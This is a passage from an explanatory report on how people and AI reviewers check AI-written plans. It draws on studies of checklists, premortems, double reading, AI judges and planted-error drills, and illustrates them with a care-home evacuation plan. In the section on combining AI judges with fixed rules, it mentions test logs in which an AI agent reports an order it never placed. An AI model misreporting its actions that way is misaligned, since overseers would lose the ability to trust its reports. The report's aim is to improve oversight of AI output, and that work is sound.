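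Checklists meant to improve reasoning have a weaker record than checklists of concrete steps. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that a mnemonic checklist improved medical students' decisions in written cases, but that attempts to force more careful reasoning have had mixed success. A question like "Have I considered other explanations?" is much harder to answer than "Has the patient had adrenaline?"

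In 1995 Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili had 48 graduate students look for faults in software requirements, which are written before a program and describe what it must do. Some students read however they liked, some used a general checklist, and others followed a procedure for finding a particular kind of fault, such as missing functions. Students who used the checklist did no better than those with no method, while students who followed the targeted procedures found more faults. Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results, so the advantage may depend on the document or on how good the procedure is.

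A list for the care home should therefore name specific things the manager can look for. "Who will supply oxygen on the bus and at the destination for each resident who uses it?" is more useful than "Are all medical needs covered?", which requires her to remember what those needs are. She also needs to build the list from the residents' records, because a list made from memory will omit whatever she has forgotten.

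People can also use such a list together with AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant does not respond to a claim. Reviewers considered each legal requirement separately. Without help, they did worse than the assistant on every requirement. With its help, they accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and correct recommendations helped more than wrong ones hurt. On most requirements, reviewers with the assistant did at least as well as the assistant alone. The experiment compared people with and without AI, so it can't show how much the list contributed to these results.

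### Redoing the sums and tracing the premises

A requirement list shows that the plan has a timetable and a destination, but not that either is right. The manager needs to check that by recalculating the important figures and looking up the facts the plan depends on.

Recalculating from the original data is safer than reading through the plan's own working. In the experiment on answer length described earlier, many people followed sound reasoning and then accepted a conclusion that contradicted it. A reviewer can avoid being led by a polished argument by writing down the number of residents and the bus capacities and doing the division themselves.

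A reviewer should first check the figures where a plausible mistake would change the decision. If each minibus takes three wheelchairs instead of four, two runs can still carry 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 wheelchairs, which is just enough. If each takes only two, two runs carry 12, and the home needs a third run, which adds 50 minutes of driving before the last residents arrive. The manager should therefore count the wheelchair spaces in a bus before checking whether the drive takes 25 minutes or 26.

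A reviewer needs to check the plan's premises against sources outside the plan, for example by finding the school's location on a flood map or calling the school to confirm that it will be open. Asking the same LLM whether the school is safe may only repeat the original mistake in different words.

The closest experiment on AI plans tested whether prompts about assumptions help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and the resulting drafts for writing tasks such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or unnecessary steps.

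One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. The group that only looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and the group that only considered the failure or change of a step accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant.

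The paper's abstract describes the assumptions prompt as the most effective at reducing overreliance, but in the main comparison neither prompt differed significantly from having no prompt. The adjusted analysis also reverses two of the raw results. The assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the raw results but has the lowest in the adjusted analysis, though the paper describes the two as consistent. People also do better on flawed plans than on sound ones in the adjusted analysis, when they did worse in the raw results. The analysis may have counted wrong answers instead of correct ones. If so, listing assumptions may have worked better than no prompt, but the experiment is only suggestive until someone confirms this.

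The assumptions prompt also saved the reviewer some work by offering possible assumptions that GPT-4o had written. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 other people while they used the prompts. Several went back to the source material, and one realised that a step relied on information the AI had not been given. A manager could check the care-home plan in the same way by asking of each step, "What must be true for this to work?" The plan depends on the school staying dry, and a flood map would show that it might flood.

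### When an explanation is worth reading

Tracing premises takes time, so an AI's explanation could help if it made this quicker. Drawing on earlier research, Lim and colleagues argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and that people do so only when it takes little effort. A reviewer who can't check an explanation learns mainly that the AI gave a reason, and an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

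Suppose the manager has ten minutes to check the plan's premises. If she has to find the sources herself and each check takes five minutes, she can check two premises. If the plan links each premise to the relevant part of a map or record and each check takes 30 seconds, she can check 20. A paragraph explaining that the school is "a safe and accessible community facility" saves her no time, because she still has to find the flood map.

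Explanations that people can't easily check may do more harm than good. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. Experienced doctors might have recognised more of the misleading explanations.

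*Show me the evidence* (2026) makes a related distinction between remedies that get people to consider the evidence themselves and remedies that help them understand the AI and its reliability. To use the first kind of remedy, the manager could ask the LLM to list every figure and assumption in the plan, with the document and page where she can find each one, instead of asking it to justify the plan. The LLM could still invent a source, but she would discover this when she looked for the page.

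### Imagining that the plan has failed

After checking individual parts, the reviewer can try a premortem, a method the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. She imagines that the plan has failed, then writes down what went wrong. This might reveal missing elements because she starts from a bad outcome instead of the steps on the page.

In 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain, and it mattered little whether they imagined it in the past or the future. The researchers studied the number and kind of reasons people gave, but did not test whether the reasons were correct. Klein cited this research when he wrote that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, but the experiments do not support so strong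 a claim.

In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem on a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, with 178 participants. It lowered participants' confidence in the plan more than listing its weaknesses, listing strengths and weaknesses, or writing a general critique. Lower confidence is useful if reviewers are overconfident, but it doesn't show that the participants found more real faults. A premortem might lower confidence in a sound plan just as much.

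The failed-step prompt in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues resembles a premortem, so its poor result is a reason for caution about premortems. But that prompt was about a step already in the plan, while a premortem is about the whole outcome. The manager might remember oxygen after imagining that a resident became seriously ill on the way, but wouldn't after imagining that the second bus had broken down.

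A premortem can also produce a long list of unlikely disasters. To limit false alarms, the manager could keep only the failures she can connect to a fact about this home, such as a resident's medical needs or a road that has flooded before. The rest may belong in a general contingency plan.

### Changing the layout or the font

Fluent text can seem more trustworthy than it should, so making a plan harder to read might seem an easy way to make people think. The best-known evidence for this came from a 2007 experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues, in which students solved more trick maths problems when the text was in a hard-to-read font. Psychologists call this reading difficulty disfluency.

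In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that difficult fonts had no effect on how many problems people solved. There was also no benefit for people of higher or lower ability, or in particular test settings. The fonts only made people slightly slower. A reviewer with ten minutes for a plan would do better to use them checking the flood map than deciphering pale grey text.

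Removing unnecessary structure may also help reviewers find errors. In the six-format study, people found planted errors more often in plain step-by-step text than in the popular outline format. But the AI had written each format separately, so deleting the headings from a finished plan may not have the same effect. A manager could ask for a plain version of the timetable, with one movement per line, so that she could count the passengers. She could keep any table that already makes such a comparison easy.

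### The care-home plan, reviewed

The next table shows which methods would probably find each of the three faults in the care-home plan. The times are illustrative and assume that the manager already has the residents' records and a flood map.

| Method | Single bus run | School in the flood zone | Missing oxygen | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short forecast before reading** | Yes, if she estimates the number of runs | Only if she thinks about the destination | Only if she remembers it | 5 minutes |
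| **List built from residents' records** | Only if it includes bus places | It raises the question but doesn't answer it | Yes | 10 minutes |
| **Recalculation** | Yes | No | No | 2 minutes |
| **Tracing the premise about the school** | No | Yes | No | 5 minutes |
| **Premortem** | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | 10 minutes |
| **Plainer layout** | Slightly easier to see | No | No | 1 minute |

With the list, the recalculation and the flood map, the manager would find all three faults in about 17 minutes. At that rate she could review three plans in an hour, so a home that receives ten AI-written plans a day would need to decide which ones to check in full. If she has only seven minutes, she could use the recalculation and the map to find two of the faults, but she would miss the one that puts residents who need oxygen at risk.

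The forecast would be the next method to add, because it might catch the bus error before the plan's neat timetable influences her. The premortem overlaps with the other methods, and its results are the least predictable. It is more useful for an unfamiliar kind of emergency, where she has no good list to start from.

The manager should also settle the destination before she calculates the times. If she corrects the timetable first and then finds that the school could flood, she has to do the timetable again. Suppose the nearest safe building is 40 minutes away. With 15 minutes for each loading and 10 for each unloading, the last residents would arrive after 3 × 40 + 2 × 15 + 10 = 160 minutes, compared with 115 for the school. She also has to check the new building against her list, because a hall that stays dry may still have no power for the residents' oxygen equipment.

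## Does a second reader, human or AI, catch what the first one missed?

A manager who has checked the care-home plan may still have missed something, so she could pass it to a colleague or to another AI system. The value of a second reader depends on how many of the first reader's missed errors they catch. If the first reader's detection rate is $d$ and the second catches a share $q$ of what is left, together they catch

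$$d + (1 - d)\,q$$

Suppose each reader catches 40% of errors when working alone. If their misses are independent, the second also catches 40% of what the first missed, and together they catch 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 64%. If the second catches only 10% of what the first missed, together they catch 46%, and the home still pays for two full reviews.

Two readers can miss the same errors without speaking to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reader has a 70% chance of catching an easy error and a 10% chance of catching a hard one. Each reader catches 40% of the errors on average. Together they catch 91% of the easy errors but only 19% of the hard ones, or 55% overall.

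Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than expected by chance, as Amoei and colleagues recount.

Two readers are also more likely to miss the same errors when they read the same material. The plan doesn't mention that four residents need oxygen, so neither the manager nor her colleague can learn this by reading only the plan. A second reader who sees the first one's verdict may also just adopt it.

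### Two people checking the same work

The largest body of evidence comes from breast screening, where two people often read each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms whose second readers could not see the first reader's decision. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women for tests, and 82 of them had cancer. The second readers therefore added 13% to the number of cancers found, but they also added 530 false alarms. That is about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than 4 for each cancer the first readers found.

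Hiding the first decision keeps the second reader more independent. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not, among 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if they could not see that decision and 33.0% if they could. When the first reader had found nothing, seeing the decision made no detectable difference. Seeing an earlier approval may make a difference for plans, because a manager's signature may carry a lot of information. A pass on a mammogram carries little, since readers pass about 95% of them.

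Hiding the first reader's decision from the second did not clearly lead to more cancers being found in England, where other readers settled disagreements. Even the first readers recalled fewer women at the centres that hid decisions, so the centres also differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study without such arbitration, in which pairs of readers caught 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 76% when they could.

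Hospitals often have two nurses check a medicine before giving it. In a simulated trial, pairs of nurses caught more errors than single nurses, according to AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018). Double checks look less effective in ordinary practice. IVTEAM's *Double checking and medication administration errors* summarises a study in which Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Most double checks were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew the first one's result, and these were no better than a single check.

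Telling a second reader what to check can matter more than adding a second reader. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a simulation in which nurses doing a second check used a checklist. They caught 15% of wrong-patient errors when the checklist did not prompt them to verify the patient's identity, and 80% when it did.

### Physicists checking automated radiotherapy plans

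Radiotherapy provides a rare test of people reviewing whole machine-made plans. Software can now outline the organs on a scan and work out how to deliver the radiation. A doctor reviews the plan, and then a physicist checks it. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) gave five physicists 20 automated plans for prostate cancer. For five of the plans, the researchers had deliberately entered a wrong dose, a wrong safety margin around the target, or both. The errors were therefore in the instructions given to the software, which had built otherwise normal plans around them.

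The physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and raised no false alarms about correct ones. They had much more trouble with margins. Two never commented on margins and so missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also objected to 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans with correct margins. Their experience ranged from three months to ten years and made no visible difference.

A second physicist would solve only part of this problem. Nine in ten of the possible pairs include someone who checks margins, and those pairs would catch every margin error, but they would also send back more than a third of the plans with correct margins. Margins are harder to check than doses because a physicist can read a dose as a number but has to measure a margin in three dimensions, and different programs draw margins slightly differently. The researchers put "NonStandardMargin" in the labels of some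 faulty plans, but this did not help. They now favour default margins and an alert when someone changes one.

Sometimes every reviewer misses the same error. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, an earlier test of this kind, none of the physicists who reviewed a scan noticed that slices were missing from it. One radiation therapist named every planted error aloud but then got distracted and approved all the scans.

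Groups of reviewers can miss errors too. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a study in which doctors reviewing plans with their peers missed 45% of simulated errors. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* puts the effectiveness of a physicist's chart check at only 60%, even if the physicist performs it perfectly. If the check doesn't cover the other 40% of errors, a second physicist repeating it would not find them.

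### How many planted errors do AI reviewers catch?

AI systems can act as second readers for very little money. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and compared how many were caught by eleven AI reviewers, some of which were the same model with different settings. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 errors at about 30 cents per paper. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the eleven reviewers caught 93.

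All eleven reviewers missed seven of the 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, all eleven would have missed the same error about once in 6,500. All seven errors were deletions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures, and no AI reviewer asked about it.

Pooling the eleven reviewers also means reading 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, though many must have been repeats. GPT-5.5 alone wrote about seven comments for each planted error it caught. Some of the other comments probably identified real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure false alarms. He also used an LLM to match comments to errors and only spot-checked the matches, so small differences between systems mean little.

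The wording of the request also affects how many errors a model finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open-weight models on 145 contradictions planted in conference papers. The models found 12.1% when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. Newer models achieve much higher rates, but the extra instruction takes almost no effort to add.

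### Getting an AI to notice what is missing

Fox and colleagues looked more closely at the weakness with deletions. They gave AI reviewers the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it. Some notes lacked a fact from the transcript, and others had a fact added or altered. They compared each reviewer's score for a flawed note with its score for the same note without the flaw.

Across eight ordinary review prompts, the flawed note got the lower score in 79% to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Chance would give 50%. Rewording the request or combining eight answers barely helped. Models from a second company had the same weakness, so changing supplier is unlikely to solve it.

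The best remedy was to have the AI list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the complete notes. Another flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of the complete notes. The best ordinary method with similarly few false alarms flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact. Even the improved methods missed most omissions. Physicians did about as well in the simulation with patient messages, although that was a different task.

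The method needs a source to list facts from, which for the evacuation plan would be the residents' records.

### Combining AI reviewers with fixed rules

Software that applies fixed rules misses different errors than an LLM does. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with correct logs of AI agents looking up laboratory results and ordering medicines in a simulated hospital records system. She made 416 copies, each with one error, and gave them to a rule-based checker and six LLM judges.

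| Fault | Caught by the rules | Caught by most AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong patient** | 100% | 100% |
| **Dose ten times too high or low** | 100% | 100% |
| **Wrong unit** | 30% | 100% |
| **Wrong code for a test, drug or referral** | 0% | 100% |
| **Laboratory result ignored** | 100% | 85% |
| **Required laboratory check skipped** | 100% | 95% |
| **Order reported but never placed** | 100% | 90% |
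| **Laboratory value misreported** | 70% | 35% |
| **All faults** | 71% | 87% |

Together the rules and the majority of judges caught 97%, close to the 96% expected if their misses were independent (1 − 0.29 × 0.13). Adding more judges of the same kind helped much less. On a scale where 1 means telling faulty logs from correct ones perfectly, the best single judge scored 0.81 and all six combined scored about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped.

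The test favors the rules because Ghafouri used only correct logs that had passed them, which made false alarms impossible. Most plans are also harder to write rules for than a potassium dose. A spreadsheet that compares passenger and seat counts would always catch the single bus run but would miss the flood zone.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct logs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. Seeing the agent's actions and the hospital records helped them a lot. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered detection of misreported laboratory values by 18 percentage points. A manager who asks a second AI to check a plan should therefore give it the source documents and leave out the first AI's reasoning.

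Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. If 1% of the logs were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. If 5% were faulty, 63% of its warnings would be correct.

### Should the model that wrote the plan review it?

Asking an LLM to check its own plan probably adds less than asking a different one. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times each, and the repeats caught no additional errors, whereas combining different models raised the total from 71 to 91. Repeats may be more useful elsewhere, because *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that models in other tests rarely found the same error twice. It also reports that AI reviews overlap with one another much more than human reviews do.

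AI judges' favouritism towards their own model family seems to be a smaller problem than shared blind spots. Ghafouri's judges at first appeared to catch fewer faults in work by agents from their own family, but the difference disappeared once she accounted for the types of fault.

A person and an AI should share fewer errors than two AIs. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues of 2,133 written medical cases, in which physicians' errors differed from LLMs' errors more than LLMs' errors differed from one another. They propose that each hospital measure the overlap between its physicians' errors and an AI's on its own cases before adopting the AI, and they know of no hospital that has published such a comparison.

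Their invented example shows how to read the result. Out of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the AI is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the AI's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (1,000 × 0.095 × 0.075), roughly half the 15 in the example. But the AI is right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong, so it could be a very useful second reader.

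Proving that errors are independent takes far more cases than most organisations have. At these error rates, two readers with independent errors would pass the test proposed by Amoei and colleagues in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. A care home will never have that many evacuation plans. It can still make the second reader more independent by giving that reader different information, such as the bus specifications and the flood map, and by withholding the first reader's verdict.

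### Does an AI critique make people more careful?

A person usually has to act on an AI reviewer's critique, which is also fluent text that she could trust too much. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by having online workers use a second AI, which searched the web, to help check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Different groups saw different parts of the second AI's work.

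The main results come from 280 sentences on which the second AI was least confident. It judged about 60% of them correctly, while people without help judged about 69% correctly. People who saw its search results and quoted evidence, but not its verdict, reached 73%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

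People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing people one argument for each side avoided this harm but gave no benefit.

Even the evidence stopped helping once the workers had more practice. By then, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them worse on the hard cases. An experienced reviewer may therefore gain less from an AI critique than a novice. However, the workers were checking single sentences that they could look up online, and many of a plan's premises are harder to check.

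A shared critique could also make reviewers less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are very weak evidence, but if reviewers of a bad plan converge in this way, the only one who would have scored it low may no longer object.

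Other reviewers ignore some or all of a good critique. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. Half of them had an LLM that checked their notes and raised a red alert when it detected a serious problem. Experts reviewed the advice in 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of it safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the officers' response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

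The officers with the LLM still wrote better treatment plans than those without it, with 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate one. But treatment failed in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference could be due to chance. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study at the same chain of clinics, reports that clinicians lost confidence in the tool after it gave unsuitable advice, and then ignored many of its good recommendations.

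Having reviewers work independently first might limit both problems. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which reviewers of research papers will submit an independent review that they cannot change. Some will then receive AI feedback, while the others continue alone for the same length of time. The second group's extra time matters because people may find more errors on a second look even without AI.

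## How can an organisation tell whether its review works?

Review can make plans worse as well as better, because reviewers sometimes change things that were right. Suppose that 3% of an AI's plans are wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of those, but they also change 5% of the sound plans and spoil half of the ones they change. Out of 1,000 plans, 30 start out wrong and reviewers correct 12, leaving 18. They also change about 48 of the 970 sound plans and spoil about 24. That makes 42 wrong plans in total, so review has raised the error rate from 3% to about 4.2%. If 30% of the plans were wrong to begin with, the same reviewers would lower the rate to about 20%.

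Let $p$ be the share of plans that are wrong, $d$ the share of those that reviewers correct, and $h$ the share of sound plans that they spoil. Review lowers the error rate only if

$$p > \frac{h}{d + h}$$

With $d = 0.4$ and $h = 0.025$, the threshold is about 5.9%. An organisation that buys a better AI and keeps the same reviewers could fall below it without noticing. If the AI errs 3% of the time, these reviewers would have to spoil fewer than about 1.2% of sound plans to do more good than harm.

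This calculation counts all errors as equally bad. With the 3% error rate, the reviewers remove 12 errors and add 24, so their work is worthwhile if the average error they remove does more than about twice as much harm as the average error they add. That is plausible if they catch errors like missing oxygen and the errors they add only make a timetable clumsier.

### Do people improve on the AI?

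*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' $g$ = 0.64, meaning a gap of 0.64 standard deviations between the average scores), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI ($g$ = −0.23).

The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g$ = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g$ = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI was again 73% accurate and the combination was 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good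 at judging when to trust the AI.

In more than 95% of these systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, as a reviewer of plans does. But most of the tasks involved choosing from a fixed list, and few of the systems wrote text. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant the loss was shrinking.

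Newer evidence suggests that it has not faded. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read experiments with generative AI. By October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53). Only 171 of the results also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone ($g$ = −0.35). The trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier fits this pattern, since physicians with the AI did better than those with ordinary resources, who scored 75%, but no better than the AI alone.

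These averages are rough because the experiments varied widely and the researchers checked the agents' work by hand on only 30 papers at each stage. Picking the better of two noisy scores afterwards also makes the benchmark slightly too high. If a care home isn't allowed to use an unreviewed plan, the comparison with people alone matters more.

Some of the loss comes from overriding an AI that was right. Interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), the economist Alex Moehring described an experiment in which people checking facts sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they overestimated their own information. In another experiment, an AI read chest X-rays better than about three-quarters of the more than 225 radiologists who took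 part, yet seeing its assessments did not improve their average accuracy. The assessments helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. Both systems gave a probability, which is much easier to follow or ignore than a ten-page plan.

People may need to find out when they were wrong before they can improve. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included feedback on the right answers. People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when there was feedback ($g$ = 0.12), and slightly worse when there was none ($g$ = −0.17). Neither figure clearly differs from zero, and no experiment had varied only the feedback. Still, reviewers of plans typically get no feedback, and planting errors is one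 of the few ways to give them some.

### Planting errors in the organisation's own plans

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations secretly put mistakes into AI output and see whether staff notice. It compares these "reliance drills" to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) also recommends planting flaws to test the people who review AI agents' work at AI companies, and notes that nobody has published such a test. Organisations can also pay reviewers a bonus for catching planted errors, as in the pay schemes discussed earlier, but a drill is useful even without one.

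The faults should resemble those the organisation's AI makes. For the care home, they could be a wrong number of bus runs, a building that lies in the flood zone and a deleted line about oxygen. The drill needs to include deletions, because the seven errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test were all deletions. A drill made up only of wrong numbers would make the review look better than it is. Hunter and colleagues suggest mixing subtle and obvious mistakes if nobody knows in advance how large a mistake is tolerable. Missing an obvious mistake is then stronger evidence of over-reliance than missing a subtle one.

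Someone outside the review has to record where each planted fault is and keep a clean copy of the plan. After the review, that person restores the original text, even where the reviewer noticed the fault, because she may have corrected it badly. Hunter and colleagues advise against drills in live work wherever nobody could be sure of stopping the mistake in time. For example, a care home could run a drill in a dry month but not during a flood warning. For nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

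A drill also needs to include sound plans, or it can't measure false alarms. A reviewer who marks a passage that nobody tampered with may have found a real fault, so somebody qualified has to check each of these marks before counting it as a false alarm.

Hunter and colleagues warn that a drill may make people anxious, lead them to distrust good output or prompt them to switch to an AI tool that their employer doesn't monitor, so they recommend a debriefing after every drill. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. Coney also suggests that reviewers rate their confidence before and after checking, since high confidence with low accuracy is a warning sign. The proposals are sensible, but neither source reports a trial of them.

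### How many planted errors are enough?

Small drills give very rough estimates of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 12 of 30 planted errors, the rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58%. If they catch 120 of 300, the interval narrows to about 35% to 46%. Both intervals assume that each catch is independent, so they should be wider if the same few people review all the plans.

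Comparing two review procedures requires more planted errors than measuring one. Suppose a new checklist raises the detection rate from 40% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant improvement at the usual 5% level, an organisation needs about 97 planted errors before the change and 97 after it.

Harm to sound plans can be even harder to rule out. With the figures at the start of this section and an AI that errs 3% of the time, review helps only if it spoils fewer than 1.2% of sound plans. To show this with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 240 sound plans without spoiling any. A care home can't run a test that large, but a hospital group or a government department might be able to.

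### Planted threats at airports

Airports have routinely planted errors for years. Real bombs and guns are so rare that a security officer could work for a long time without seeing one, so the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a weapon to the scans of some passengers' bags. When the officer suspects a threat, she presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, she has to check the scan again with the image removed, so that the test doesn't stop her from finding a real weapon.

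In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering 1.2 million planted threats and 728 officers. They compared these results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more planted threats also did better in the covert tests. An officer whose planted-threat score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing. This is good evidence that how well reviewers catch planted errors is related to how well they catch real ones.

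The officers caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted ones, so their score on planted items overstated how well they detected real ones. Some planted threats are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 X-ray images with planted threats. They judged that 34% either contained a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed a threat where no attacker would hide one. The share was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for those in a bag.

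Reviewers could recognise planted errors in plans in similar ways. A wrong bus time might be the only number not repeated elsewhere in the plan, or a clumsy deletion might leave "as described above" referring to nothing. The airport's scores also rose over the years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether officers had become more skilled or had seen the same images too often. They recommend replacing the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

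The airport recorded only hits and misses. It did not count how many harmless bags the same officers stopped, so an officer could have raised her score by pressing the button more often.

It takes many tests to judge one person. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an officer, such as compulsory retraining. At that level, at least 80% of the variance in officers' scores reflects real differences between them. Reaching that reliability took an average of 214 planted threats per officer. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a reviewer who checks ten plans a day would meet a planted error about every three and a half working days and reach 214 after nearly three years. A small organisation should therefore pool its results to judge the procedure and avoid ranking its reviewers.

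### Why an override rate proves little

Counting how often reviewers override the AI takes much less work than planting errors, but the count is hard to interpret. The next table shows three invented teams.

| | AI plans wrong before review | Errors corrected | Sound plans changed | Override rate | Plans wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team A** | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| **Team B** | 30% | 10% | 0% | 3% | 27% |
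| **Team C** | 3% | 40% | 5%, half of them spoiled | 6% | 4.2% |

Teams A and B have the same override rate, although one reviews perfectly and the other misses nine errors in ten. Team C overrides the AI twice as often as either and makes the plans worse. A manager who saw only the override rates might conclude that Team C was the most independent.

Counting edits can be just as misleading. In Biro and colleagues' simulation with patient messages, at least 13 of the 20 physicians failed to fix the error in each faulty draft. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, or seven to nine physicians per draft. So at least four physicians edited each draft but left the error in. An organisation that judged review by logged edits would have counted them as careful. Three-quarters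 of the physicians considered the drafts safe, so asking them would not have revealed the problem either.

A log should also record doubts that led to no change. In the experiment with teaching videos, Dong and colleagues found that experts revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). A log of revisions would hardly have distinguished the two cases, whereas the experts' stated disagreement was a far better sign of whether the AI was wrong.

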